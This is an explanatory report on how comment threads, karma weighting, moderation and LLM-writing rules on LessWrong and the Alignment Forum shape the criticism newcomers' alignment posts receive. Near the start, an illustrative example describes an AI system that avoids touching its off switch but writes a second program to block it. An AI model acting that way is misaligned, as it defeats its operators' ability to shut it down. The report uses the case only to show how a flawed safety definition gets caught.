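# Comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as criticism of newcomers' posts

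## How a post becomes a public discussion on the two sites

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where people publish and argue over work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Posts read like long blog articles or informal papers. Readers comment underneath, and a comment and all its replies make up a thread. A junior alignment researcher who has no supervisor or journal referees may get criticism only from these threads.

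### Two sites, one database

LessWrong is the older of the two sites. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began writing with others on a group blog about how to reason well despite one's biases, and in 2009 he moved to LessWrong, then a new community site. Ruby, a member of the site's team, recounts this history in the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019). The site's stated subject is still human rationality, but Yudkowsky's writing drew in many readers who worried about powerful AI, and alignment has been a major topic there ever since. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit, now runs both sites.

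The Alignment Forum opened as a beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site from about 2015. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold gave several reasons for the change. The old site was hard to maintain and hard to bring new researchers into. It also served only one approach, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and researchers with different approaches needed to talk to one another. Arnold also thought that specialists needed a "semi-private forum" for some discussions, but that much of LessWrong's value had come from letting newcomers listen in and catch up.

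LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two front ends that share code, user accounts and a database, according to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but material from LessWrong appears on the Forum only if someone decides to put it there. In 2021 the Forum had between 50 and 100 members, whom its administrators had invited to post and comment there directly. Several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or roughly four and a half comments per post.

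### Why objections carry so much weight here

Many of the posts are conceptual alignment work. They present arguments, definitions and proofs about how to make AI systems safe, which no experiment yet tests directly. Suppose Ines, a recent mathematics graduate, writes her first post. She calls an AI system "shutdown-safe" if it never interferes with its own off switch, and proves that any system with a certain kind of goal is shutdown-safe.

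Ines can't test her theorem by experiment, as a chemist can test an idea about a catalyst, because nobody has built a system of the kind it describes. Proof-checking software could confirm that her conclusion follows from her definition, but not that the definition captures what people want from a machine that accepts being switched off. It may miss cases. For example, a system could write a second program that blocks access to the switch. The first system would never have touched the switch, so the theorem would remain true, but the operators still couldn't turn the system off. To learn of this problem, Ines needs somebody to think of the case and tell her.

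Researchers in the field also lack an agreed standard for judging such work. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal for volunteers to test a review process, says that common standards of quality are hard to create because alignment is "quite preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share methods or a settled idea of a good result. The appeal also reports that many people in the field want more review. In the meantime, objections in comments expose many of the faults that a failed experiment or a referee's checklist would reveal in other fields.

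### One post, step by step

Ines publishes on LessWrong. Because she is new, the moderators review her post before anyone else can see it. They also classify it as either "Frontpage" or "Personal blogpost". A Frontpage post has to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain more than to persuade. Any other post stays a Personal blogpost, which the home page hides unless a reader chooses to see them. A technical argument like hers would normally qualify for the front page.

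The LessWrong home page ranks recent posts with the formula used by the technology site Hacker News, which divides a post's score by a power of its age, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*. A post therefore sinks as it ages unless it gets new votes, and votes in the first hours raise its rank the most. The moderators also pick about three posts a week as "Curated" and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

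Anyone with a LessWrong account can now comment, though a new user's first comment goes through the same check as Ines's post. Authors need more than 2,000 karma, the site's running score for each user, to delete comments on their own front-page posts, so a newcomer like Ines cannot remove an objection.

If the post impresses an Alignment Forum member or a moderator, that person can promote it, which copies it to the Forum. Ines keeps ownership of the text and may answer comments on it there, but she does not become a member. An administrator explained under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that members are more like curators than authors, because every member can promote anybody's post or comment, and that most people with posts on the Forum are not members.

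She could also have submitted the post on the Forum herself. It would still have appeared on LessWrong while she waited, and the administrators would have promised to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they refused. If several members are already debating a post on LessWrong, the administrators take that as a sign that it belongs on the Forum.

| | On LessWrong | On the Alignment Forum |
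|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, after the moderators' check | Posts, comments and votes | Reads, and may submit a post or comment for a decision |
| Newcomer with a promoted post | The same | Also answers comments on that post |
| Alignment Forum member | The same | Posts and comments without review; promotes other people's work |

After a post is promoted, LessWrong shows comments by members and non-members together under it. The Forum at first showed only comments by members and comments that someone had moved over. The team then added a sorting option that includes the LessWrong comments, announced in *LW Update 2018-08-03* (2018), and let any member move a comment from LessWrong to the Forum's copy of a post. If another newcomer finds the flaw in Ines's definition, a researcher who reads only the Forum may not see the objection until a member moves it there.

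### Karma, and how a few votes can outweigh many

Karma is the score of a post or comment, and also a user's running total from those scores. Readers raise it with upvotes and lower it with downvotes. The official advice is for readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which is not quite the same as judging whether something is true.

Votes do not all count equally. A reader who clicks once casts an ordinary vote. A reader who holds the button down casts a strong vote, and its weight grows with the reader's own karma. These are some of the steps on the scale in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024:

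| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote grows much more slowly than karma, from 6 points at 1,000 karma to 16 at 500,000. Still, a strong vote at the top of the scale equals sixteen ordinary votes from beginners. Ruby's justification is that users who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than people who have just signed up.

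Under the rule in *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a comment automatically starts with its author's ordinary upvote and a post with its author's strong upvote. Ines has no karma, so her post would start at 1 point. A post by an author with 25,000 karma would start at 10.

Suppose her post gets two comments. The first, from a reader with 40 karma, describes the second program that guards the switch. The comment's score starts at 1 and rises to 13 when twelve readers, each with less than 1,000 karma, give it an ordinary upvote. The second comment, from a user with 6,000 karma, calls this whole line of work a dead end without saying why. Its score starts at 2. Two readers with 30,000 karma each then strong-upvote it, adding 10 points apiece and raising its score to 22.

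The second comment ranks above the counterexample, although only three people, including its author, supported it and thirteen supported the counterexample. If the two veterans had clicked once instead of holding the button for a strong vote, the second comment would have had 6 points and ranked lower. If the same two had strong-downvoted the counterexample, its score would have dropped from 13 to −7, with twelve readers for it and two against. The displayed score is the weighted sum of the votes, but readers can see how many votes were cast by moving the cursor over it.

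LessWrong lists the comments with the highest karma first by default. This was the default in the August 2018 update, and in late 2026 the site still sorted the 266 comments on *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), one user's page of brief notes, by top score. Replies stay nested under the comment they answer, so replies to a low-scoring comment also appear lower on the page. One reader complained in a comment on the *LessWrong FAQ* that this order also favours people who comment early, because their comments keep collecting votes that later ones have no chance to get.

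The points a comment earns also add to the commenter's total, which affects the weight of their future votes. Having few points is a disadvantage for newcomers. In LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, an organiser of the Dovetail fellowship, which trains people in the theory of agents, invited the fellows to introduce themselves there before posting their research, because "everyone needs a bit of karma to get started".

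Comments have a second score, made up of agreement votes, which record whether readers think the comment is right and do not affect its karma. The two scores are separate because, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, a reader may want more of an interesting argument while disagreeing with it, or may find an argument weak although its conclusion is true. The dead-end remark could thus show 22 for karma and −15 for agreement and still keep its place at the top. Posts have no agreement score, so a reader who thinks Ines's post is well argued but wrong has to write a comment to say so.

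The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma score. On LessWrong it appears beside the ordinary score, marked with the Greek letter omega, while on the Forum it is the only score visible. Every vote on shared material changes the LessWrong score, and votes from people with Forum voting rights also change the Forum score. Arnold wanted a number that would "more closely represent what technical researchers think". Under the 2018 rules, a LessWrong user who was not a Forum member could also vote there once an administrator had moved one of their comments to the Forum, but this did not give them the right to post.

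### What counts as a substantive reply

Scores and comment counts show little about whether Ines has received criticism she can use. This report therefore uses a narrower term, "substantive reply", for a comment that identifies a claim in the post and gives a reason that could change the author's or a reader's mind about it.

Ines cannot tell from a score of −7 which line of her argument anyone objected to, or why. A reaction, one of the small labelled icons that readers can attach to a comment, may be more specific, but it still leaves out the reason. Praise such as "Great first post, very clear" is welcome but doesn't address the theorem. Advice to shorten the introduction concerns only the writing, but some comments about wording are also objections to the argument. For example, someone who points out that she uses "interfere" in one sense in the definition and another in the proof is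 objecting to the proof. A moderator's notice that the post does not suit the site is a judgement about the site's standards, whereas a comment from the same moderator arguing that the theorem proves too little would be a substantive reply.

The reason need not be correct. A mistaken objection counts because Ines can examine and answer it. A new argument in her favour also counts. Length and politeness don't matter. A rude sentence counts if it contains the counterexample, but paragraphs about the importance of the topic don't count, however many there are or however courteous they are.

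A comment that says "This has been discussed before" and gives a link is harder to classify. Newcomers should expect such comments, since the *New User's Guide* asks them to address existing arguments and warns that moderators may turn down a post and point its author to earlier material. The link may well lead to a decisive refutation. But an idea isn't false just because it is old, and a bare link leaves Ines, the person least equipped to guess, to guess which of her claims the older discussion damages and how. The comment is a possibly valuable pointer, but not yet a substantive reply. It would become one with an added sentence such as "Your theorem ignores systems that build other systems; the linked post shows why that breaks definitions like yours."

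Whether a sincere question that names no flaw counts depends on what it contains. Someone who asks Ines "What happens if the system writes another program?" may not know the answer, but the question counts because it addresses her claim that the definition secures control over the switch and gives her a case to test it against. When she tries to answer, she will find the counterexample. "Could you say more about your motivation?" does not count, since it has no bearing on whether any claim is true. "What exactly do you mean by 'interfere'?" is an intermediate case because it points to a claim but gives no reason to doubt it. It is best left out of the count, even though her answer may expose the problem and lead someone else to post a substantive reply later in the thread.

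### The founders' claim about peer review

In their launch statement, which the EA Forum reproduces, the people who built the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. An online forum now looked more promising to them because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The team repeated the point in 2021, when it listed a forum's advantages. These included immediate publication and the "distributed rating of quality", which the team also called "peer review", in its own quotation marks.

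The gloss stretches the term, because a rating is a vote, and a journal referee who returned a number without a report would not have done the job. The claim about speed is plausible from the design alone, since comments can arrive within hours of publication. Whether the review is also more comprehensive depends on who comments, because nobody on either site has a duty to read Ines's proof. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the organisers of a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field, takes nearly the opposite view. It grants that online distribution is extremely rapid and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but it calls the feedback "extremely uneven" and says that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. The two accounts differ most on newcomers' posts, because an unknown author's first post starts with no popularity. Counting the substantive replies to these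 posts can help to decide between the accounts.

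## Which newcomers' posts are allowed to appear

A count of replies to newcomers' posts leaves out the posts that moderators never published. If the moderators approve Ines's post and nobody comments on it, the post still has a public page. She can send the link to a researcher, and somebody looking for work on off switches may find it a year later and see the flaw. If the moderators reject it, the reader who would have thought of the second program probably never sees her definition. The moderator may have read little more than the opening, and was deciding whether the post belonged on the site, not whether her definition was good.

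Rejected authors have to get past the moderators before they face the ignored author's problem of finding readers. Moderators remove the posts they think weakest before anyone can comment, so figures on how often newcomers get replies cover only the posts that were approved.

### The tightening of 2023

Until early 2023, the moderators approved almost anything that was readable or earnest. They often approved even posts they thought were bad, and downvoted them. Then many people arrived who wanted to talk about AI. These newcomers seemed to care more about AI than about the site's standards of argument, and moderators kept seeing questions that the community thought it had settled years before. In April 2023, the team announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that it would moderate more heavily, especially new users.

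The announcement compared LessWrong to a university, where undergraduates learn, graduate students and professors do research, and everyone must be admitted before taking part. A moderator added in the comments that a first post is "something like an admissions-essay". Its author should explain in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is. Fiction and long manifestos were likely to fail, partly because a moderator with many submissions cannot quickly tell whether they are good. The comparison is apt in a way that doesn't help Ines, because an admissions office judges applicants without refereeing their research, and the moderator likewise wanted to know whether "this person" could make useful contributions.

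Posts about AI face a higher bar than others because, according to the moderator, there are so many of them. Someone whose post on AI had failed was advised to spend about 16 hours reading and about four thinking about a single open sub-question, and then write again. The moderator also drafted a list of common failures. One was proposing an AI that does nothing, which the moderator called "a very expensive rock", since other people will go on building systems that do things. Another was proposing an AI that does something that sounds good in English, without explaining how to get it to do that.

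One reader asked the team to distinguish between repeating an old argument and challenging a basic assumption. The reader's example of an old argument was that a computer can't do harm because people can just unplug it. Ines's post is about an off switch, so a hurried moderator could easily mistake it for another unplugging post. She can best guard against this by naming the earlier work on shutdown in her opening paragraph and explaining what her theorem adds to it.

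### Why more submissions mean a stricter check

In April 2023, a moderator described deciding which newcomers' posts to allow as a classification task. Moderators will make mistakes, but they can choose whether to reject more good posts or allow more bad ones. The right choice depends on how many newcomers are arriving.

Suppose 100 newcomers each submit a first post, 5 of the posts are good, and the moderators approve 80% of the good posts and 10% of the weak ones. On average, they would publish 4 good posts and 9.5 weak ones, so about 30% of the published posts would be good.

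Suppose AI is then in the news and 500 people submit, but still only 5 of the posts are good. Moderators who judge as well as before now publish 4 good posts and 49.5 weak ones, so the good share falls to 7%. Readers see about twelve weak posts for every good one, up from two or three. Some will stop opening posts by unfamiliar authors, which also hurts the four who wrote good posts.

The moderators can restore the old mix by raising their standard, but they would also reject more good posts. Suppose they give every post a score, the scores of good and weak posts form two bell curves of equal width, and the moderators can move only the pass mark. Pass rates of 80% for good posts and 10% for weak ones put the centres of the curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Raising the pass mark until good posts are again 30% of those accepted would then let through only 42% of the good posts and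 1% of the weak ones.

| First posts (5 good) | Good posts passed | Weak posts passed | Good published | Weak published | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 500, same pass mark | 80% | 10% | 4 | 49.5 | 7% |
| 500, higher pass mark | 42% | 1% | 2.1 | 5 | 30% |

More than half of the good authors now get a rejection, even though their posts are no worse than before and the moderators are no less careful. Moderators could avoid this by telling good posts from weak ones more accurately, but that takes time. At ten minutes a post, reviewing 100 posts takes about 17 hours and reviewing 500 takes about 83.

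The argument assumes that the extra 400 posts contain nothing good. If newcomers in the busy month were as able as those in the quiet one, 25 of the 500 posts would be good, the share would stay at 30%, and the team would not need to raise the bar for readers' sake. The team did think the new arrivals were a worse match on average. Earlier newcomers had mostly found LessWrong through related blogs or machine learning research, while later ones came because AI was in the news. Their view is plausible, but it rests on the moderators' impression of the people they were turning away.

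### Rejection messages and the public list

In May 2023 the team opened a public page listing the posts and comments it has rejected, usually with a reason. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, many people wasted time on weak posts if moderators approved them and left the voting to readers, but nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes if they blocked posts privately. With a public list, they could block more and still let others check their decisions. An author who disagrees can message the team, raise the matter in the monthly open thread or write a post about moderation.

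The team also argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to submit, because a rejection brings quick feedback from moderators instead of downvotes from a crowd. At least one newcomer agreed, telling the moderators that a clear rejection would have been better than the downvotes and criticism their first posts received. The trade is less attractive for Ines, because she would avoid the downvotes but also miss hearing from the one commenter who had a counterexample.

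Moderators reject posts by ticking boxes, each of which sends the author a prepared paragraph. The reasons in 2023 included:

- low-quality or introductory material about AI;
- no engagement with earlier discussion of the topic;
- an introduction that does not make the main point clear;
- muddled reasoning, such as conclusions that do not follow from the premises;
- an article copied from a blog and not adapted to LessWrong's readers.

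Moderators often add a message of their own or send one instead. A later version of the paragraph on AI advises authors to try again with something short that makes their strongest argument, and warns that this differs from academic habits. A mathematics graduate such as Ines could well go against this advice, because she learned to put definitions first and the interesting consequence last. A moderator who reads only her opening would see the definitions but not the consequence.

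How many newcomers' posts fail is hard to establish. In the spring of 2023, a moderator reported that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day from new users and accepting two or three, and was also rejecting a few posts a day. These figures suggest that roughly four in five new users' comments failed, but they come from a few unusually busy weeks and don't give a rate for posts. By January 2025, moderators were reviewing about 20 posts and comments a day from fairly new users, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. In early 2026, a critic of the site's policy counted 507 posts published in February by all authors. On the rejection list, the same critic found only about a dozen cases in six months in which a moderator had personally given AI writing as the reason. Software had made the great majority of such rejections. Neither count includes the number of first posts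 submitted, which is needed to calculate their acceptance rate.

### How often a new user may write

A newcomer who passes the first check still faces limits on posting and commenting. In January 2025, a user with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. A user with −1 karma or lower could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Users with negative karma faced heavier restrictions if several people had downvoted their recent work.

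These allowances include comments on one's own posts, so they limit a newcomer's ability to answer criticism. If five readers object to Ines's theorem on the first day, she can reply to three of them, or to only one if early downvotes have taken her total below zero. A critic with more karma has no such limit. The votes cast that day also have the most effect on how many other people see the post.

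The moderator who designed the system compared it to a spam filter that sometimes catches the wrong person, who can try again the next day. One experienced user objected that a single opponent could get somebody restricted by strongly downvoting a few of their replies. The designer answered that the limits based on recent karma require several different downvoters, but conceded that this safeguard worked poorly. People who comment a lot have usually collected a few downvoters already, so one more strong downvote can trigger a restriction. The safeguard doesn't apply to new users with negative total karma. The designer excluded them on purpose, saying that such accounts are more often spam or badly confused, and apologised in advance to the users who were neither.

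### Text written by language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the moderators' task harder because weak posts no longer look weak at a glance. The team published its first general rule in March 2025, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Authors could use a model as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least one minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited output could go in a labelled section that stayed folded until a reader opened it.

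Some readers asked why the source of a text should matter if the text was good. One moderator replied that models let large numbers of people submit material without checking it, and that moderators needed material they could trust without much work, as well as material that was true. A commenter gave a different reason, which became central to the later policy. People who write something themselves are testifying that they think it, and others can ask them why. This matters a good deal in a thread about conceptual alignment work. If a critic asks Ines why she defined "interfere" as she did, and a model chose the definition, she may have no answer, and the exchange would then end without exposing the flaw.

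A year later, in March 2026, the team replaced the rule. It admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the ban on typical AI style had in practice been a ban on using models at all, which it had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. The new rule divides text by who produced the wording:

| Must go in a labelled block | May stay in the ordinary text |
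|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially rewrote | A person's own wording of facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| Whole phrases borrowed from a model | Individual terms picked up from a model; computer code |

Detection software scores the text outside the blocks of labelled model text, and the site automatically rejects a post whose score exceeds a threshold. The team extended this check from new users to established ones and announced a lower threshold for everyone. The rules now formally treat the two groups more equally, but the blocks mainly help established users, since the team warned that a new user's post would probably not be approved if it consisted largely of labelled model text.

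Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, raised the most detailed objection. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in Nanda's own style and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have put a warning label on several of Nanda's most widely read posts, and Nanda expected readers to take the label as a sign of "slop" and skip them. The moderators answered that they had not been thinking of dictation, that light tidying of a transcript was fine, and that the detector had scored all four of these posts at zero. Nanda then proposed letting authors declare instead that they stood by a text as if they had written every word. A moderator refused, because many new users already made such declarations about text that a model had plainly written, and even some high-karma users misjudged their own text. Authors could ask the team for an exception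 before publishing.

An established author got the rule clarified in a comment thread, but a newcomer whose post the software rejects has to message the moderators and persuade them that a person wrote it. The moderators may still turn the post down for other reasons. It is unclear how often the software rejects posts that people wrote themselves. LessWrong's moderators use the detector Pangram, which the EA Forum's moderators found "remarkably accurate" in months of internal use. One new member reported that two other detectors had rated three of the member's papers, written without AI, as 55% to 70% likely to be machine-written, and worried that such tools penalise the orderly prose favoured on LessWrong. Neither report includes an error rate for first posts on LessWrong.

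Another critic argued that the rule would drive away people who get models to do good alignment research, because they would have to overcome readers' distrust of the label as well as produce the research. A moderator replied that models may do any amount of the research as long as a person writes it up, and that in early 2026 models could not yet do useful alignment research on their own. The second point will stop being true if models keep improving. The argument from testimony is a better defence of the rule because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. A reader who wants to question an author about a proof is worse off if the author hasn't thought it through, however polished the proof is.

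### The Effective Altruism Forum's labels

The EA Forum, which shares many users with LessWrong, labels AI-written posts and leaves them up. It first required authors to disclose heavy use of models. Some authors then disclosed uses that the rule didn't cover, while others claimed at the top of a post to have thoroughly edited text they had barely touched. Since 3 July 2026, Pangram has therefore scored each post, and the site has attached one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", or none. Authors can see the label while drafting and can ask the moderators to change it. The moderators wanted to avoid a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result.

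If software wrongly flags Ines's writing as AI-generated, the EA Forum's policy is better for her than LessWrong's. On the EA Forum, her post gets an unfair label, but readers can still open it and object to the theorem. On LessWrong, they can't see the post unless her appeal succeeds.

Labels don't reduce the number of posts, and having too many hurts newcomers too. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a 2026 complaint, a regular reader described opening the list of all posts and finding perhaps 15 to 20 for the day, most of them with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but had begun to skip long, complicated posts by new users with no upvotes because a model had usually written them. Ines's post would have all of those features. In the invented example, the twelve weak posts for each good one would also lead readers to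 skip newcomers' posts, which is the best argument that LessWrong's strictness helps the newcomers it lets in.

### What an author can learn from a rejection

*[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, a draft of the guide for new users, included a promise of feedback for authors whose first posts were rejected. This feedback can be very short. *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity*, an essay proposing that intelligence arises from connections and feedback loops, received a notice that it did not quite meet the bar for new users. The notice gave the reason "LLM-generated content" and linked to a fuller standard explanation. This helps the author decide what to do next, such as rewriting the essay in their own words. But the notice contains nothing about intelligence, so it is not a substantive reply as defined in the first section.

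Many of the longer prepared paragraphs fail the same test. The one on muddled reasoning lists several possible faults, including strange premises, inferences that don't follow and ignorance of the basics, and the author has to guess which the moderator had in mind and where they occur. A personal message could easily pass. If a moderator pointed out the second program to Ines, she would have the most valuable criticism available to her, whether or not her post was rejected. But in their draft answers for rejected users, the moderators warned that they might not reply to an appeal and could not have a long exchange. If her post were rejected, Ines would have no thread in which to defend or repair her definition.

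One rejected newcomer, who had proposed a way of measuring whether an AI is aligned, described on the EA Forum how little the responses to their submission had helped. By this account, they were first told that the post was too simple, and after they added detail, that it was too complicated. A moderator then explained that, as a general policy, they were not reading the post closely enough to judge it, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author took this to mean that they should write about something else first, tried the open thread instead, and was banned. Only the author's side is public in full, and the two pieces of advice may have concerned different faults. The moderator was at least candid that in first-post review, moderators decide whether a post should take up readers' time without reading it closely themselves. On the EA Forum, a reader told the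 author that the rejected post was scattered and very hard to follow. The author thanked them for "honest, genuine feedback" and agreed that the order of the paragraphs could be better.

In 2021 the Alignment Forum had a dispute about membership. A doctoral student in machine learning had applied twice through the website in 2020 and got no reply. The student was then writing a review of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, with a co-author who was already a member. The student applied a third time and again got no reply. When the co-author asked a moderator, the two learned that people mostly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them. The review appeared on the Forum under the co-author's account, and the student could not answer comments on it there. Afterwards the moderators declined to make the student a member, and one admitted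 that nobody was currently responsible for such decisions.

An administrator apologised and explained that a software bug had stopped a co-author from answering comments. The application form was a way to send the team information for its next round of invitations, and should have been labelled as such. The team had considered the student and decided against an invitation, though the administrator granted that it might have a blind spot about interpretability. The team kept the Forum closed because nearly all the researchers it had consulted beforehand had said they would not take part in an open one.

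The student's remaining complaint was that authors whose work the Forum passed over never learned why. The administrator estimated that giving feedback on every post and comment would take two or three people working full time, and feared that bare refusals would make authors angrier than the existing system. The student answered that people who resent a one-sentence reason would surely resent silence more, as long as they knew in advance to expect only one sentence. The administrator then proposed a queue for submissions. The Forum now has one, and it gives authors one-sentence reasons.

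## Which posts get a substantive reply and which get none

After the moderators approve Ines's post, each reader decides whether commenting on it is worth the time. Thinking of replies as the result of these decisions makes it easier to predict which posts will get none.

### When a comment is worth a reader's time

Let *p* be the chance that a reader who studies a post will find something useful to say about it. Let *V* be the value of saying it, expressed as the number of minutes the reader would gladly spend to have made a useful comment. Let *C* be the number of minutes it takes to study the post and write the comment. The reader comments if

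*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose two posts are equally good, but one defends a short claim about off switches in two pages and the other takes thirty pages of proofs in new notation to reach an equally important claim. A typical reader considers a useful comment on either post worth an hour of their time, and has an even chance of thinking of one after studying the post. The short post takes 15 minutes to study and the long one takes six hours. Writing the comment takes another ten minutes. A specialist who already knows the mathematics could study the proofs in an hour and a half and would have an 80% chance of finding something to say.

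| Post and reader | *p* | *p* × *V* | *C* | Comments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claim, typical reader | 50% | 30 min | 25 min | Yes |
| Thirty pages of proofs, typical reader | 50% | 30 min | 370 min | No |
| Thirty pages of proofs, specialist | 80% | 48 min | 100 min | No |

These numbers are invented, but they would have to change a great deal before the typical reader commented on the proofs. That reader would have to think a useful comment was worth more than twelve hours of their time, compared with just over two hours for the specialist.

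Readers also have to guess whether a post is worth the effort before reading it in full, based on its title, opening lines, score and author's name. If a reader believes that only one in ten posts by unfamiliar authors is worth discussing, the time worth spending on the short post drops from 30 minutes to 3, which is too little even to read it. Readers can recognize a familiar name without effort, and it raises their estimate, so a newcomer can miss out on a reply that an established author would have got for the same text.

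The number of comments is a poor guide to how good a post is. A blunder in the first paragraph takes two minutes to point out, but a gap on page 22 may go unmentioned for years. A convincing post can also leave readers with nothing to add. The LessWrong essay *Writing That Provokes Comments* describes reading something beautiful and true, having nothing to say except "I agree!", and just upvoting it. A newcomer who gets no comments can't tell whether everyone agreed, nobody could follow the post, or nobody opened it.

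She does have one advantage over whoever wrote the thirty pages, since a reader can think of the second program without checking any of her proof. The relevant time is how long a reader needs to reach the weakest point, which in conceptual alignment work is often a definition or an assumption near the start.

### Upvoted posts that nobody discussed

Around the start of 2022, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy told a weekly online meeting of alignment researchers about *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a post written with Alex Appel that had been up for more than five weeks without a comment. The post deals with naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that it is physically part of. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that are too uncertain to settle on a single probability distribution and so work with sets of them. Another participant was struck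 that a first formal answer to a problem that had been open for years had received no comments, and went looking for similar cases.

The results appeared in *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. The searcher went through about 200 Alignment Forum posts and picked out those that met four conditions:

- the post had at least 20 points;
- nobody except its authors had commented on it or linked to it on the Forum;
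- it was more than two weeks old;
- it was original research, not an announcement or a link to something published elsewhere.

Several posts met all four conditions. The searcher offered the list as a set of examples, not a complete count, and it doesn't give a rate of neglect. Some of the posts may have had comments on LessWrong that did not show on the Forum, and others may have been so clear that they needed no comment. The 20-point condition also excludes most of the posts that matter here, because a newcomer's post that starts at 1 point and stays there could not make the list, however good it was. The search does show that researchers can upvote a post and still not discuss it.

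Kosoy was not a newcomer either. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview about this post, Filan (2022) introduced Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had worked on alignment for about seven years and had already appeared on the podcast once. Newcomers who get no replies tend to conclude that the community has judged them unfavourably. Kosoy's case is a good reason to doubt that, because the post had a well-known author and an important subject but still got no replies for five weeks. The effort of reading the post is a more likely explanation than its author's standing.

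The searcher suggested much the same. The holidays had kept people busy, the proofs took time to digest, and only some readers of the two sites could follow them. Once the post had left the Forum's front page, nobody would look at it again unless it came up in a search. One reader's reply fits this account. They remembered seeing the post and really wanting to look into it, but the "dense, novel math notation" made them put it off until they forgot. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise.

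The same reader added that a comment summarising the post would have helped. In the invented example, suppose somebody posts a short summary, which isn't itself a substantive reply but identifies the two lemmas the argument depends on. If that cuts the specialist's reading time from 90 minutes to 25, the total time falls from 100 minutes to 35. This is less than the expected return of 48, so the specialist now writes a substantive reply.

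Another reader in the discussion asked whether a poor comment on a good post is better than none. The searcher thought it probably was, because something that seems obvious to a reader may be new to the author. Others proposed a flag for posts that need feedback, which would return them to the front page at intervals until their authors were satisfied. In one version, people who commented on a flagged post would earn double karma, with the extra points coming from the author. Ines has no points to give, so that version would suit her less well than it would suit Kosoy.

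The infra-Bayesian post did eventually receive comments. One reader admitted to having been "intimidated by all the math" and hoped to understand it at some point. About a year after publication, Kosoy reviewed the post and described its most serious difficulty, an apparent conflict between human preferences and a principle of monotonicity. Roughly, the theory does not allow an agent to think that running an additional computation makes the world worse, whereas most people would object to a computation that produced suffering. Kosoy could state this objection precisely after years of work on the theory, but Ines is less likely to find the main problem with her own definition.

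### Two first posts with negative scores

One new LessWrong user suspected a bias against newcomers after their first post went badly. They looked through the 48 posts filed under a tag for AI safety teaching materials and found two by new users, their own and one other. Both were first posts, and they were the only posts under the tag with negative scores (−8 and −12).

If scores were unrelated to who was new, the chance that the two new users would have the two lowest scores would be 1 in 1,128, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the author chose this tag after being downvoted in it, and people whose posts do well rarely look for such patterns. The count may also leave out successful beginners, since someone whose first post earned many upvotes a year earlier would no longer have counted as a new user.

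Even a real difference in scores would not show that readers marked newcomers down for being new. One commenter thought neither post was especially good, because the site already had plenty of introductions to AI risk and the post at −12 lacked paragraph breaks and a clear conclusion at the top. The person who had done the count replied that two mediocre posts should have scored between 0 and 5, and the commenter agreed that −12 was far below that. To separate bias from quality, somebody would have to show readers the same posts with and without the authors' names.

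The count covers votes on popular explanations, so it isn't direct evidence about replies to conceptual alignment work. Still, a reader commenting on the complaint finally explained what was wrong with its author's downvoted posts.

### Why qualified critics stay away

A post full of proofs needs specialists to give it a substantive reply, and in 2019 many of them took little or no part in LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, had been at a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority didn't participate on either site, or did so much less than Dai would have liked. Dai had no chance to ask them why, so asked the sites' users in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*.

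Many of the answers were about time. One respondent thought that talking in person added more value per minute than commenting. They could have written quick comments, but expected to make mistakes that readers, unlike listeners, would hold against them. Another felt that readers should have treated posts as informal research conversation instead of judging them against the site's best essayists. A third, who worked mostly alone and wanted more comments, wasn't surprised that people with access to research retreats seldom posted.

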